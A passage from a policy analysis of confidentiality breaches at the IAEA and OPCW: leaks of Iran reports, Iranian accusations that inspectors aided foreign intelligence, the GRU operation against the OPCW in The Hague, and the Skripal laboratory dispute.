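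Official releases are harder to date than the leaks. The IAEA leaves the marking "For official use only" on reports it publishes. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued that September, is on the agency's website with the marking on its first page. The November 2025 report has the same marking, and Iran Watch, a website that collects documents about Iran's weapons programmes, hosts a copy. A marked copy on another website is poor evidence of a leak, because it may have come from the IAEA after the Board released it.

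The table covers four of the five quarterly rounds between November 2025 and November 2026. It includes only reports with a documented press account, so it cannot show what share of all the agency's papers on Iran leak. But four same-day leaks in about a year are enough to call the practice routine. The agency can expect these reports to be in the news within hours, so they are not secret in practice.

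The dates do not show who leaked the reports. A same-day leak could have come from someone with a GovAtom account, or from a member of the Secretariat who waited until the report was posted in order to hide among its many other readers. A journalist who has "seen" a report may have received the file or read it on a diplomat's phone.

A leak before posting would reveal more about the source, because far fewer people would have had the text. Russia alleged such a leak of a different document, a UN Secretary-General's report on Iran. Zakharova (2020), in *Briefing by Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Maria Zakharova*, complained that news agencies had quoted the report before member states received it. If she was right, an ordinary delegate was an unlikely source. The accounts of the four IAEA leaks in the table all describe reports that member states already had.

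The Reuters story of November 2026 supplements the report with remarks by unnamed diplomats, one of them senior, which is a hint that its sources were diplomatic. Reporters in Vienna evidently talk to people who could show them a report, so diplomats in general are plausible suspects, but this doesn't implicate any particular delegation.

### Russia's complaint and the Natanz leak

The leaks caused an unusually public row in 2020. According to TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA* (2020), Western news agencies published excerpts from a report on Iran on 5 June, minutes after Board members received it. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador in Vienna, said it took five minutes, in a tweet reproduced in Iran News' *Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous*. He added that the agency's regime of confidentiality "doesn't work at all". The five-minute figure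 is his estimate, but the later same-day leaks make it believable.

Ulyanov was "absolutely sure" that the Secretariat was not at fault. He blamed individual member states that hoped to create "an unhealthy atmosphere around Iran", but offered no evidence. Eleven days later, in *Statement by Russian Governor of the IAEA Board of Governors*, Ulyanov (2020) told the Board that the leaks were seriously hampering its work and called on the Secretariat to start devising practical measures against them. These positions are compatible because the Secretariat runs the website, even if a diplomat misuses it.

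He also used the leak to argue that the matter was of no immediate proliferation concern. Now that the contents were public, he said, people could see that the events, if they had happened at all, were 20 years old. A diplomat who condemns a leak can still end up debating the leaked text, which weakens whatever secrecy remains.

Copies soon spread beyond the big news agencies. PassBlue's *The IAEA Voices ‘Serious Concern’ Over Blocked Access to Certain Iranian Sites* (2020) quoted a second report of 5 June, including the size of Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, posted the full text of that report, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), on its website. *Iran Defies the IAEA* (2020), an analysis dated 10 June, links to it in a footnote, so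 the full report was apparently public six days before Ulyanov spoke to the Board.

On 19 June, the Board probably released the report that Ulyanov had complained about. The IAEA's public list of its Board reports on Iran gives that date for two reports, GOV/2020/15 and GOV/2020/30. GOV/2020/15 cannot have been issued that day, because a paper with a higher number is dated 5 June. If 19 June is the release date, the press had GOV/2020/30 about two weeks early.

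In December of that year, Reuters cited a leaked confidential IAEA report that Iran planned to install three more cascades, or linked groups, of IR-2m centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* explained that the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the major powers allowed only the older, less efficient IR-1 there. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, promised legal action. In Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report*, he said that Iran had already asked the agency to give member states fewer details.

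Iran had some reason to be sensitive about Natanz, since the underground plant was apparently built to withstand bombing. But the plan would take Iran past a limit it had accepted, so the other parties to the deal had an interest in knowing about it. The IAEA has since published, in six languages, a paper on Iran dated 4 December 2020 that is almost certainly the one that leaked.

### Iran's letter of 2021

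Two months after the Natanz leak, Gharibabadi set out Iran's case in a letter to Grossi, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954. The letter describes GovAtom more fully than the news stories do. He wrote that more than 1,000 people from all the member states could read confidential reports there, including some who had left their countries' missions but still had active accounts. Iran is an interested party, and it is not clear how it counted the accounts. But if former diplomats do keep their access, that violates the need-to-know rule, and the Secretariat could fix it without anyone's permission.

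Iran wanted the agency to stop relying on GovAtom and to send the reports only to members of the Board. This would cut the number of readers from more than 1,000 to 70 if each of the 35 governments on the Board had two accounts. It might do little to reduce leaks, because one willing reader is enough to leak a report, and the governments with the strongest views on Iran tend to sit on the Board. It would also not address Iran's accusation that the Security Council released reports before the Board had decided to.

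Iran's second complaint in the letter was that reports gave quantities of nuclear material in grams and described how its plants were built and run. It pointed to a technical annex to its safeguards agreement that allows the agency to publish a list of facilities and the amounts of material in "effective kilograms". Under the model safeguards agreement, this figure for enriched uranium is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% would come to about 159 effective kilograms (440.9 × 0.6²), and so would nearly four tonnes of uranium enriched to 20%. Both count as highly enriched, but only the 60% material needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. A report in effective kilograms could therefore hide how close Iran's uranium is to weapons grade, which is what most worries other governments.

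Iran also considered the existing marking, which it described as "restricted distribution", too weak, and wanted the agency to stamp every report on its nuclear activities "confidential". This change would let Iran veto publication of the Director General's reports if the consent rule it cites for declassifying safeguards confidential documents also applied to them.

The existing difference between the labels makes some sense. The agency writes its quarterly reports for governments, which have to decide what to do about Iran. The label "safeguards confidential" suits the underlying material, such as plant designs, that only certain staff need to see. The constant leaking of reports with a thousand potential readers is therefore weak evidence of how well the agency protects its inspection files. The two categories overlap, however, because staff draw on those files when they write the reports,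 and Iran says it has repeatedly asked the Secretariat to treat everything inspectors gather as confidential.

The commission modelled on the OPCW's was one of thirteen proposals in the letter. It would have struggled to find one leaker among a thousand readers, but it would have put Iran's complaint before people who do not work for the Director General. Iran also asked for a section on confidentiality in the agency's annual report, and for an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards, over breaches it did not describe in the letter.

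The Secretariat published the letter five days later, as Iran had requested, under a two-sentence cover note that took no position on it. In practice, the agency still marks the reports "For official use only" and still includes exact stockpile figures, and the leaks have continued. On 15 November 2026, two days after the latest leak, Iran's foreign ministry complained again, this time of a "structural and intentional flaw" in the agency's management that it blamed on American and European pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Years of inaction are good evidence that the system is badly designed for secrecy, but much weaker evidence that anyone at the agency intends the leaks.

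### Does publication need Iran's consent?

In its letter, Iran challenged the Board's decisions to publish as well as the leaks. It relied on the clause in paragraph 5 of its safeguards agreement that allows "summarized information" on nuclear material to be published "if the States directly concerned agree thereto". Iran concluded that the Board may publish only summaries, and only with Iran's approval.

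On the wording alone, Iran has a good case. The paragraph permits publication in only one situation, and only if the state agrees. A report that gives exact quantities, recounts visits to particular sites and quotes Iran's letters is hard to describe as a summary. Iran could even object to the posting on GovAtom, which is open to every member state, because the paragraph only lets the agency inform the Board.

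Some of the reports, however, fall at least partly outside the paragraph, which protects information that the agency obtains in connection with the safeguards agreement. From 2016 the agency was also checking Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal, including the limit on centrifuge types at Natanz. The deal had its own confidentiality clause, which committed the agency to take "every precaution" to protect secrets. As Iran quotes it, the clause does not require Iran's consent to publication.

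The IAEA can also cite Article XII.C of its Statute, which requires the Board to report a state's non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, so Iran can no longer argue convincingly that only the 35 Board members may know the details. However, informing other governments is different from posting a report on a public website.

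In practice, the Board has published freely. The IAEA's public list includes 31 papers on Iran dated from 10 February 2021, the day after the agency circulated Iran's letter, to the end of that year. The list does not record whether Iran agreed to their release, but it is hard to believe that Iran approved all 31 after protesting in writing. Under general treaty law, later practice helps to interpret a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning, but Iran's protest suggests that they do not.

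Iran therefore has the stronger reading of the text, at least for detailed information from ordinary safeguards inspections, and the Board acts as though the consent requirement did not exist. The model agreement lets either side take a dispute about interpretation to arbitration. In its 2021 letter Iran asked for meetings and new procedures instead, although Gharibabadi had promised legal action two months earlier. A tribunal might have agreed with Iran about publication, but it might also have examined how Iran was carrying out the rest of the agreement.

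### The Parchin draft

A leak in 2015 exposed a document that the IAEA had never meant to publish or circulate among its members. It concerned Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where the agency suspected Iran had once done work related to nuclear weapons. On 14 July 2015 the agency and Iran agreed on a road map for settling questions about such past activities. The IAEA has published the road map, but the two sides put the practical terms for Parchin in a separate, confidential arrangement.

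That August the Associated Press published what it described as the text of an unsigned draft of the arrangement. Under the draft, Iranian experts would take the samples at Parchin themselves. The US Congress was then deciding whether to reject the nuclear deal, and opponents cited the draft as proof that Iran would inspect itself. Director General Yukiya Amano replied that such statements misrepresented the agency's work. He called the arrangement technically sound and said he had a legal obligation not to make it public.

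In September Iran announced that its own technicians had taken samples at Parchin without inspectors present. The agency said it had monitored the process and was satisfied that the samples were authentic. The leaked draft had been right about who would take the samples but had described the safeguards on the sampling poorly, and Amano could not fully correct the impression it left without disclosing the arrangement.

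Far fewer people would have had the Parchin draft than have a quarterly report. This should have made the source easier to find, but the candidates still included the agency, Iran and any government that had obtained a copy. For a state negotiating access to a military site, this kind of leak is more worrying than early publication of a report that the Board will probably release anyway, because it exposes terms the state accepted on the understanding that they would stay private.

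### The case for the leaks, and the reply

The best defence of the leaks is that they let the public hold the agency and governments to account. Governments use the Director General's reports to decide whether to censure Iran or refer it to the Security Council, and they decide within days of receiving them. If the text came out only after the vote, outsiders could not question the agency's findings or their own government's response in time to influence the outcome.

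Early access allows outside analysts to criticise a report before the Board acts on it. The agency issued a long report on Iran on 31 May 2025, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Between those dates, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) criticised the report for omitting some of what the institute regarded as Iran's efforts to overcome bottlenecks in a nuclear weapons programme. Whether or not the criticism was fair, it concerned the agency's own work, which few outsiders are equipped to check. The institute's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) appeared on 9 June 2026, the day before the four governments asked for the reports to be made public.

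Ulyanov replies that leaks harm the discussion they are supposed to inform. The first story usually consists of a few sentences chosen for their news value, and a government that leaks a report can point a reporter to the passage that suits it. By the time other delegations arrive at the Board, the public debate has started without them. This worry is reasonable for the first hours after a leak, but much weaker once the full text is online and anyone can check what the early stories left out.

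Iran's more fundamental objection is that it let inspectors in on certain terms, which no diplomat or journalist has the right to waive on its behalf. Iran links the disclosure of nuclear information to threats to its security, and it had raised the danger of armed attack on its facilities as early as 2005. Even a state with nothing to hide might give inspectors only the minimum if it expected newspapers to report on their visit. Iran's lack of cooperation has many other causes, but the leaks give it an argument that neutral states can take seriously.

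The accountability argument seems to me stronger for the quarterly reports on present evidence, mainly because the Board releases many of them anyway and a leak makes them public while they can still affect a vote.

The case for leaking is weaker for the Parchin draft, because the leak exposed an unfinished text that the agency could not lawfully explain. The Board could get most of the benefit without leaks by releasing each quarterly report on the day it goes to member states. Iran would object that it had not consented, but it makes the same objection to current releases.

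## Accusations that inspectors passed information to other states

Since at least 2010, Iran has accused IAEA inspectors, and lately the Director General himself, of secretly giving its information to foreign intelligence services, which it says use the information to kill scientists and attack nuclear plants. This accusation is graver than one of leaking to the press and harder to verify, because outsiders can detect a secret handover only if someone produces a document or a witness. Iran has not published evidence of a handover.

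### The murdered scientists

In November 2010 a bomb killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari in Tehran. A separate attack wounded his colleague Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who soon became head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran's intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, said that IAEA inspectors include "spies from intelligence services", but he did not identify any.

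A year later Iran made a narrower complaint. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) quoted a letter in which Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told Yukiya Amano, then Director General, that the agency had made scientists into targets by publishing their names in its November 2011 report on possible weapons work. The report named only one scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and alluded to researchers at three universities. The UN Security Council had already put Fakhrizadeh on its public sanctions list in 2007. Assassins killed him in November 2020, but by then Israel's prime minister had singled him out by name on television. Iran could reasonably object to the agency naming anyone, but publishing a name is different from secretly giving it to a spy.

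The better-known version of the accusation dates from January 2012, when a motorcyclist killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, a 32-year-old nuclear scientist, by fixing a magnetic bomb to his car. Iran's deputy UN ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, told the Security Council there was "high suspicion" that the killers had used the sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*. The foreign ministry's spokesman went further and said inspectors had identified scientists and "given their names to the terrorist groups", in remarks that emptywheel's *Once Again, Iran Protests IAEA Leaks* (2014) quotes from Iranian television.

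To support the accusation, Al Habib said only that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. The agency's spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, replied, "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* adds that Ahmadi-Roshan was not on the sanctions list, although Abbasi-Davani was. Tudor's statement that the agency did not know him is hard to reconcile with a meeting, unless the inspectors met him among other plant staff and nobody in Vienna noted his name. But even if the inspectors knew who he was, the meeting would show only that they could have passed on his name, as his colleagues also could have.

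In an earlier case, Iranian authorities apparently looked into whether a co-worker had leaked information about Darioush Rezaeinejad, whom gunmen shot in July 2011, according to *Iranians Finger Mole In Nuclear Scientist Murders* (Schone and Cole, 2011). The claim is third-hand, since the article cites an Associated Press story about an IAEA member state's intelligence report. It is still plausible, because whoever carried out several attacks in Tehran in two years must have had helpers there, and people who could follow a man to his daughter's kindergarten could probably also find out his name.

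Most observers suspect Israel of the assassinations. A former senior US intelligence official told Kreider and Momtaz that people in his field usually assumed Israel was responsible, though an Israeli minister called the charge over Ahmadi-Roshan's death "completely baseless". Iran has also blamed the United States and Britain, and in July 2012 Moslehi added France and Germany, according to Reuters' *Iran blames France, Germany for atomic scientist assassinations* (2012).

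That September, Abbasi-Davani said in a speech at the IAEA's headquarters that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He had survived a bombing himself and may well have believed it. AFP's *IAEA chief rejects Iran's 'terrorism' charges* (2012) reports that Amano waited a month before calling the claim baseless, because he had not wanted to "dignify" it with an answer. Western diplomats told Reuters, in a story carried by IOL, that Iran was trying to divert attention from its obstruction of the agency's inquiry into weapons research.

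Iran also objected in a formal note dated September 2012, which the IAEA published in *Communications dated 18 March 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013). In the paragraph on confidentiality, Iran complained that the Director General's report gave the number of centrifuges and the amounts of nuclear material. It did not mention scientists' names in that paragraph, although this would have been a natural place to present evidence against particular inspectors. The 2012 accusation therefore rests on assertion and one reported meeting.

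### The documents of June 2025

In early June 2025 Iran announced that its spies had obtained a large archive of secret Israeli papers. On 10 June the Iranian news agency Fars quoted an intelligence source who said the archive showed that the IAEA had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel "through secret channels". According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, Fars also alleged that the agency had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. If the archive does show this, it would provide the evidence that was missing in 2012.

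Iranian media published a first batch two days later. According to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025), it included a 2016 letter in which Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, asked Rafael Grossi for a meeting. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) dates the request to 10 May. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, and ambassadors routinely ask each other for meetings. He did not become Director General until December 2019.

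Most of the other papers were emails about a university panel discussion in November 2020. In one of them Zafary-Odiz wrote that she was uncomfortable about sitting beside an academic who would discuss Israel's nuclear programme while she ignored it. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* concluded that the papers were largely her personal academic correspondence. Ynet is an Israeli outlet and Iran International is critical of the government in Tehran, so neither is neutral. But neither describes an Iranian letter to the agency or a list of scientists among the papers, and Iran had good reason to publish its best evidence first.

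The papers may not be genuine either. Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the human rights organisation Miaan Group, pointed out that Iran had released screenshots, which hide the data needed to check a file's origin. He also noted that the papers had page numbers in Persian-Arabic script and that Iranian hackers had broken into academic email accounts before. The wider set of material may still be real. Grossi said on 9 June that it seemed to refer to Soreq, an Israeli research centre the IAEA inspects, according to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*.

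Even if Iran did find one of its letters to the IAEA in an Israeli file, that would not show who put it there. Israel is a member of the IAEA, so its officials can read the Director General's reports, which sometimes quote Iran's letters. Israel could also have stolen the letter from Iran or from the agency. Theft from the agency is plausible because Iran itself has acquired highly confidential IAEA documents, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

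In September 2025, Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, put forward a version of the theft theory. He alleged that Israel had spied on the agency and said the Israeli files included photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. Nobody has independently verified this. His account fits poorly with the June claim that Grossi "fully implemented" Israel's orders, although intelligence services do sometimes watch people who work for them.

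Israel's ability to steal Iranian secrets is much better established. In 2018 its agents removed what Benjamin Netanyahu called a "half ton" of documents on Iran's nuclear programme. According to The Jerusalem Post, a significant part of what the IAEA knows about the programme came from that raid. The documented transfers of information therefore went from Israel to the agency. States may lawfully give the agency information, and Iran would understandably suspect that the agency gave Israel information in return.

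Grossi called the accusation "lies" in November 2025. He said that the nuclear sites Israel had attacked that June were publicly well known, as was much of what went on inside them. This is a good answer about the sites' locations, but it has less bearing on the scientists' names or on building details that only an inspector would see.

A related Iranian complaint concerns the agency's official reporting rather than secret disclosures. Iran says the agency paved the way for the bombing with its critical report of 31 May 2025, which led the Board to find Iran in non-compliance the day before the attack. Grossi stands by the report and denies that it provided diplomatic cover, according to The New Arab's *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on*. Sending the report to the Board was part of his job, whatever effect it had.

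### Sabotage and enemies in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Iran's official news agency, IRNA, reported another accusation in *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). Iran claimed that breaches at the IAEA had exposed sensitive information that attackers later used against safeguarded facilities. IRNA's summary of the claim identified no plant, inspector or document and included no reply from the IAEA.

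*Iran Says UN Watchdog Has Exposed Sensitive Nuclear Information* (Sinaiee, 2021) notes that observers have widely attributed years of attacks on Iranian nuclear sites to Israel. In June 2021, attackers struck a manufacturing plant at Karaj and damaged IAEA cameras there. Iranian officials wondered whether the cameras had helped the attackers. The agency categorically rejected the idea, and that December it agreed to let Iranian experts examine a sample camera, one of the few practical tests of an Iranian suspicion.

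Published reports could have been of some use to a saboteur, since they describe how many centrifuges Iran has and where it plans to install more. But to get a bomb into a guarded building, attackers would also need someone inside or access to the supply chain. In 2010 Iran itself described such a campaign. The methods it listed included the sale of faulty equipment, the abduction of scientists and the Stuxnet computer worm, none of which depends on an inspector.

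The latest and most personal accusation came in early November 2026, when Mohammad Eslami, who now heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become "one of our enemies" and was "relaying information on to them". Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported no evidence and no immediate response from the IAEA. Anadolu Agency's *İran*, a Turkish account of the same interview, adds that Eslami called this an abuse of an international organisation's powers.

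Eslami's claim that Grossi relays information to Iran's enemies is also a vague assertion. He may have meant Grossi's quarterly reports to the Board, on which the United States sits, but Iran accepted that system when it signed its safeguards agreement. If he meant a private channel, he gave no way to check it. The United States has other sources in any case, and was openly offering a reward for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

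### The pages from Fordow

Iran and the IAEA agree on the main facts of one recent case. IAEA inspectors visited Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant near Qom, on 14 May 2025. They used a design information questionnaire, the form on which a state describes a plant to the agency. At the end of the visit, they took some of its pages to Vienna instead of returning them to the agency's working area at the plant.

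The IAEA wrote in its report of 3 September 2025 that the pages contained "some description of the interior of the facility", but nothing that compromised its security. The agency regretted the oversight and returned the pages to Iran on 26 May, twelve days after the inspection. Iran wrote on 14 August that the two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement, and objected to their continued designation, the accreditation an inspector needs to work in a country. The agency called this unjustified "because the incident did not involve any breach of confidentiality".

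That is probably right if a breach requires an outsider to have seen the pages, since nobody has produced evidence that one did. But that is a narrow test, and the OPCW's wider rules also cover staff who create a clear risk of disclosure. Whether the inspectors did so depends on where they kept the pages for twelve days, which the IAEA did not explain. The rule that the pages should stay at the plant presumably existed to prevent this kind of mistake. The IAEA was also judging its own staff, with no outside body to review the decision.

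Iran's handling of the case also invites some suspicion. It objected to the inspectors eleven weeks after the agency had written to explain the error. The United States had bombed Fordow in between, which understandably made a description of the plant's interior look more sinister in August than in May. The case is good evidence of careless handling, but it provides no evidence of espionage, because the world had known about Fordow since 2009 and nothing public connects the pages to the attack.

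### Richter, Heinonen and the UN commission in Iraq

Older cases offer firmer evidence. Roger Richter, an American IAEA inspector, resigned after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. On 19 June he told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that safeguards could not have stopped Iraq from secretly making plutonium for weapons. Because he testified publicly under his own name, it is clear who gave what information to whom.

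Regulation 1.06 still bound Richter after he resigned, so his testimony was a breach to the extent that it used non-public information he had learned at the agency. In much of it, however, he argued that the inspection system was weak, as an informed outsider could have done. He resembles the OPCW's dissenting inspectors more than the spies Iran describes.

Iran's complaint about Olli Heinonen is much less well documented. He ran the safeguards department from 2005 to 2010 and later advised the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal. INFCIRC/954, Iran's 2021 letter, asked the agency to investigate him but did not describe any breach, so the complaint is another unsupported assertion. When a former head of safeguards comments on Iran professionally, readers cannot tell whether he is drawing on published reports or remembering protected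 files, but the same is true of any expert who leaves the agency and keeps working on the subject.

The strongest precedent for Iran's suspicions involves the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq repeatedly accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying for the United States. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post*, citing US government employees and documents, that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and equipment in the UN teams to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. He wrote that they did this without UNSCOM's knowledge.

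If a government can use an inspection body without its leaders' knowledge, Amano and Grossi could be sincere in their denials about Iran and still be wrong. But UNSCOM was easier to exploit than the IAEA because it relied heavily on staff lent by governments and on intelligence help from the United States. IAEA inspectors are normally the agency's own employees, and the state they inspect can reject them. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission whose staff worked for the UN, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. The UNSCOM case shows that inspections can provide cover for espionage, but it is not evidence that this happened in Iran.

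### Why unproved accusations still affect access

Under the model safeguards agreement, a state may object to an inspector at any time without proving a breach, and the agency must then propose someone else. Iran objected to two inspectors in June 2010. The agency answered that it had "full confidence" in their professionalism, according to the IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), but the decision was Iran's. The agency loses people who know the plants with each such objection. It described the two from Fordow as experienced.

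Suspicion can also affect what a state tells the agency. In September 2012 Abbasi-Davani told the newspaper *Al-Hayat* that Iran had given false information about its nuclear programme because of foreign espionage. He did not reveal who had received it, according to Physics Today's *Iran claims to provide false information about nuclear program because of spies* (2012). If the recipients included the IAEA, the fear of leaks had made less reliable the declarations that inspectors are supposed to check.

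In September 2021 Iran limited the agency's access to the Karaj plant, three months after the attack there. The following month, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation said the country would have to limit cooperation unless the agency restricted access to sensitive information. Iran went much further after the June 2025 war, enacting a law on 2 July that suspended cooperation with the agency. Three days later an adviser to the speaker of parliament said that Grossi could no longer enter the country and accused him of giving scientists' names to Israel, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025).

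Accusing inspectors of spying may also put them in danger, even if the accusation is false. By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran because of the fighting. Diplomats told reporters that they still feared for inspectors' safety after the fighting ended, given the fierce criticism from Iranian officials and media.

In August 2025 Iran proposed that the agency request each inspection of an undamaged plant "on a case by case basis". The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The two sides reached a deal in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran formally ended it in November after the Board passed a resolution critical of Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked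 nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Eslami maintained that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions.

Fear of leaks does not explain all of this. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that its reason was the threat of further American attacks, according to the Associated Press. Iran also has not behaved as though it regarded every inspector as a spy. Between June 2025 and February 2026 it let inspectors into each of its undamaged nuclear facilities at least once, except for a power plant under construction, the Associated Press reported from a confidential IAEA report. Those were presumably the places it would most want to hide from someone choosing the next targets. Anger about the attacks, bargaining over sanctions and a wish to conceal the state of its uranium could each explain much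 of Iran's behavior.

The accusation is useful to Iran because the IAEA has no good way to rebut it. The agency cannot prove that none of its employees ever talked to a foreign intelligence service, and opening its access records to Iran might reveal what other governments had told the agency. But Iran has weakened its case by using the word "spying" loosely. In October 2014, according to emptywheel, Iran's ambassador said that a Reuters story about the date of a planned meeting confirmed that "spying exists in the agency".

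The loss of access has measurably weakened the IAEA's monitoring of Iran. The agency aims to detect within one month if a state diverts roughly enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Its inspectors last saw Iran's stockpile on 10 June 2025, according to AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*.

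## Hacking and espionage against the two agencies

Outsiders have also tried to get the agencies' information without an inspector's help. The public record describes five such cases in some detail, including eavesdropping on a Director General's telephone calls. The best documented case involved a car full of hacking equipment outside the OPCW.

### The car park in The Hague

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, who were preparing to break into the OPCW's network. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* says the civilian Dutch intelligence service and Britain helped. A longer version of the announcement, in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), says the men had arrived on diplomatic passports, hired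 a car and left it at the hotel next door to the OPCW with their equipment in the boot. The equipment was running when the Dutch intervened. They escorted the four out of the country and announced the operation nearly six months later, on 4 October.

The evidence is good by the standards of spying cases because the officers abandoned their equipment. American prosecutors charged the four, along with three other GRU officers, on the day of the Dutch announcement. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, data from at least one item showed that it had been used earlier at a hotel in Switzerland and another in Kuala Lumpur. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* adds that one officer's laptop had connected to a hotel network in Lausanne in September 2016, during an anti-doping conference whose guests included victims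 of hacking. The charges are allegations, and the men live in Russia and will probably never stand trial. The three governments also worked together, so their accounts are not independent.

These accounts give no sign that OPCW staff noticed the car. Director-General Fernando Arias told the Executive Council on 9 October that the Dutch foreign ministry had briefed him on 4 October. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the Secretariat had found "no evidence of information compromise" from the activities the Dutch had observed. If the OPCW first heard of the operation in October, its staff had five days to look for six-month-old traces.

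Arias's assurance covers only what the Dutch saw. In the same speech he acknowledged other attempts to break into the OPCW's systems with malicious software, and promised member states a report on them. According to the OPCW, his predecessor, Ahmet Üzümcü, had told the Council in July that such software was arriving more often and becoming more sophisticated. Neither man said whether any of it had worked. The British statement attributes two remote attempts on the OPCW to the GRU, one in April and one in May, so the campaign continued after the four officers were expelled. In the May attempt, OPCW employees received emails that appeared to come from the Swiss authorities.

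PoliticsHome's *Revealed* reports that the GRU first tried to hack the OPCW from Moscow and sent the team when that failed. According to the American charges, the GRU sent travelling teams either when remote hackers had failed to obtain log-in details or when the accounts they had got into did not give access to the information they wanted. If the second reason applied in The Hague, the GRU already had access to some OPCW accounts. The team's presence in the car park is therefore weak evidence that the earlier attempts had failed.

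The officers' aim is also uncertain. The OPCW was then checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury that March. It was also about to investigate the attack at Douma. American prosecutors allege that the four planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory that works for the OPCW was analysing chemical agents, including the one from Salisbury. Dutch officials nevertheless considered a link to the Skripal case unclear, according to Oman Observer's *Dutch 'thwart' Russian cyber attack on OPCW* (2018).

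The American charges suggest how the GRU might have used OPCW files. They allege that the conspirators published private or medical information about some 250 athletes under the name of an invented activist group, after altering some of the documents. An inspection agency that lost files to such hackers would have to worry about forgeries as well as disclosures.

### The Skripal laboratory finding

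On 14 April 2018, the day after the Dutch stopped the GRU team, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, made public what he described as confidential results from the Spiez laboratory. He said that the Salisbury samples contained BZ, which incapacitates people but does not normally kill them, and its precursor. He added that BZ had been in American and British arsenals and that Russia had never developed it. According to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, he argued that the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better and asked the OPCW why its report had left the finding out.

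The German broadcaster DW reported that Lavrov also mentioned finding A234, one of the Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agents, alongside BZ in the samples, but called its presence strange because it evaporates so readily.

Üzümcü responded four days later, telling the Executive Council that a BZ precursor called 3Q was in a control sample, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. Al-bab explains that control samples are used to check that laboratories are doing their job properly, so the substance had no connection with the Skripals. Üzümcü's explanation suggests that Lavrov's information was at least partly genuine, since a BZ precursor was in the material for analysis, but that Lavrov had drawn the wrong conclusion from it, whether by mistake or on purpose.

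The OPCW could correct him fairly easily because the full explanation was short and revealed little. Yukiya Amano had not had that option with the leaked Parchin draft.

It is not publicly known how Lavrov got the results. Despite the timing, the men in the car park are an unlikely source, since the Dutch stopped them before they could reach Spiez and the OPCW found no sign that they had taken anything. Someone could have hacked the OPCW or the laboratory remotely, or a staff member of either, or an official of a government that had the results, could have leaked them. Russia may also have seen Ian Henderson's Douma assessment early, again by an unknown route.

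### Iran's copies of IAEA reports

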